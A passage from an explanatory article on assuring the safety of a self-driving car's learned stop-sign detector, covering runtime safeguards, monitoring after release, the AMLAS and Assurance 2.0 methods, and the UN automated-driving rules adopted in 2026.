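In the earlier example of an injury limit, the car could run at most one stop sign in two million. A detector that fails on one sign in 1,000 would need safeguards that catch 99.95% of its failures. A map that lacks one stop sign in 1,000 catches 99.9% if its gaps are independent of the detector's misses. With that map, the car would run one sign in a million, twice the limit. The gaps may not be independent, because a temporary sign at roadworks is likely both to be missing from the map and to look unusual.

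**Out-of-distribution detection** flags inputs that differ from the training data, based on either the image itself or the network's internal activity. It could detect fog beyond the tested haze level, but it might miss a half-hidden sign on an ordinary street because most of the image resembles the training data. False alarms limit how sensitive the check can be. If it flags 2% of normal frames at ten frames per second, it raises a false alarm every five seconds on average, and a car that slowed down each time would be useless. Requiring several flagged frames in a row reduces false alarms but delays the response.

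**Plausibility checks** compare the network's outputs with each other and with what is physically possible. A stop sign doesn't jump ten metres between two frames or vanish while the car approaches it. These checks can remove brief false detections and fill short gaps, but they can't recover a sign that the network never detected. The battery estimator's monitor could compare an estimate with voltage and temperature, but there is no equally simple measurement for detecting a stop sign.

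**A second sensor or algorithm** can find signs that the network missed entirely. A lidar may pick out the reflective plate, and a second camera with a different network may recognise the sign. Both cameras could still fail in the same fog, so the developers have to measure what share of the detector's actual misses the safeguard catches. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 99.95% of them, they need about 6,000 independent misses, and the safeguard must catch every one. At one miss per 1,000 signs, the car would have to pass about six million signs.

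The vehicle can also slow down in bad weather, a measure outside the AI system. Burton notes that this can reduce both the number of errors and their effects, and allows engineers to relax the requirements on the network. This may be easier than proving that another detector is nearly perfect.

### Checking the argument after release

According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires a data life cycle that accounts for insufficiencies found after deployment. These are hard to find because a car that misses a stop sign has no record of it. The manufacturer needs indirect evidence, such as a disagreement with the map, a sign detected only at close range, a complaint or a traffic citation. If the detector misses a sign that is also missing from the map, the log will contain no disagreement.

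The low permitted failure rate also limits what monitoring can show. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive ten hours a day and pass two stop signs per hour. Together they pass 20,000 signs a day. At the permitted rate of one failure in two million, the manufacturer should expect one failure every 100 days. If a redesigned sign made the cars fail ten times as often, they would fail about once every ten days, and the manufacturer could notice the change within a month or two. If the rate only doubled, the manufacturer might not notice for more than a year.

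Monitoring works better when it tracks the assumptions behind the argument. The manufacturer can record how often the cars meet dense fog, how many frames the pre-processing rejects, or how often the second sensor detects something the first missed. These events are far more common than failures to stop. If the cars meet fog three times as often as the developers assumed, the manufacturer can recalculate the risk before anyone gets hurt.

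After retraining the network, the developers have to repeat the tests that the old weights passed. If they move images of missed signs from the verification set into the training data, they also need new verification images. Otherwise they would be testing the network on its own training data.

### AMLAS and Assurance 2.0

Hawkins's example closely follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a method for arguing that a learned component is safe. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) describes its six stages: safety scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment. At each stage, developers fill in a template for that part of the argument with evidence. If a later stage fails, they return to an earlier one. The four data properties in the stop-sign example also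 come from AMLAS.

AMLAS assumes that the safety requirements from the surrounding system are correct and that the evidence for them is elsewhere in the safety case. It also assumes supervised learning, so Imrie and colleagues had to adapt it for components that learn by trial and error. These components have no fixed set of labelled data, so the adapted version uses a training plan and test plans instead.

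Assurance 2.0, developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, focuses more on the logic of the argument than on the order of the work. It builds on claims, arguments and evidence, and adds defeaters, which are explicit objections. Developers have to refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. For example, "The images come from Germany" would be a defeater for the claim that the images represent British roads.

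It also limits the steps in an argument to five types. One is substitution, which replaces one claim with another that is equivalent or more useful. Replacing the three safety requirements with an mAP of 0.90 is a substitution, so the developers would have to support it with a side claim, a separate statement that justifies the step. The side claim would be that any detector with that score meets all three requirements, and a reviewer could refute it with a single counterexample.

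Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles based on Assurance*, find that AMLAS demands complex and costly evidence, concentrates on development and has little support from software tools. Assurance 2.0, in their view, has no standard way to make sure that developers have thought of every relevant claim. They propose dividing the work into requirements, testing and the period after release, and checking each phase for problems with people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and the environment. One author works for Wayve, which develops self-driving software.

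The checklist could prompt someone to ask about the camera's mounting height, but it can't guarantee that anyone will think of a folding stop arm. A team could use both methods, following the stages of AMLAS to produce the evidence and using defeaters to challenge it.

### Who assesses the argument, and the UN rules

Under European Union rules for fully automated vehicles, approval authorities or their technical services assess the driving system before the manufacturer may sell it. In Canada, manufacturers certify their own compliance, according to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. A manufacturer there has to find someone to review its assurance argument critically.

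On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 will bind countries that approve vehicles before sale under a 1958 agreement, including Japan, South Korea and European Union members. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include Canada, China and the United States. According to Mondaq, each member of the 1998 agreement decides whether and how to put the regulation into national law.

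Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) put their entry into force roughly a month away, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027. The later date is more credible for Regulation No. 185. The United Nations' formal notice (2026) recorded receipt of the draft on 28 July and allowed six months for objections, so the regulation cannot take effect before late January 2027.

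The rules set no fixed performance figures, so the 95% and the 80 metres don't come from them. The manufacturer must submit a safety case showing that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. That claim covers risk from any cause, so the safety case needs all three arguments. An auditor also examines the company's safety management system, which must cover the whole life of the product. The manufacturer must show that its test methods, including simulations, are credible, and must monitor and report how the vehicles perform on the road. The vehicles must record safety-relevant data. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the draft required manufacturers to report critical and significant occurrences.

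The driving system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This benchmark applies to the whole system, so a detector that is worse than a person in fog could be acceptable if the car slows down or does not drive in those conditions. A manufacturer that wants to rely on the detector's ability in fog will need measurements of human performance, which the haze test lacks. Mondaq also lists a prohibition on self-modifying AI, which shouldn't affect a detector with frozen weights.

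The rules leave much to assessors' judgement. A proposed amendment of June 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. For artificial haze, they would have to state which kinds of fog it can represent. A separate guidance document is meant to help manufacturers and authorities interpret the requirements consistently and to explain what evidence is needed. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the World Forum may adopt it in March 2027, at least a month after Regulation No. 185 could take effect.
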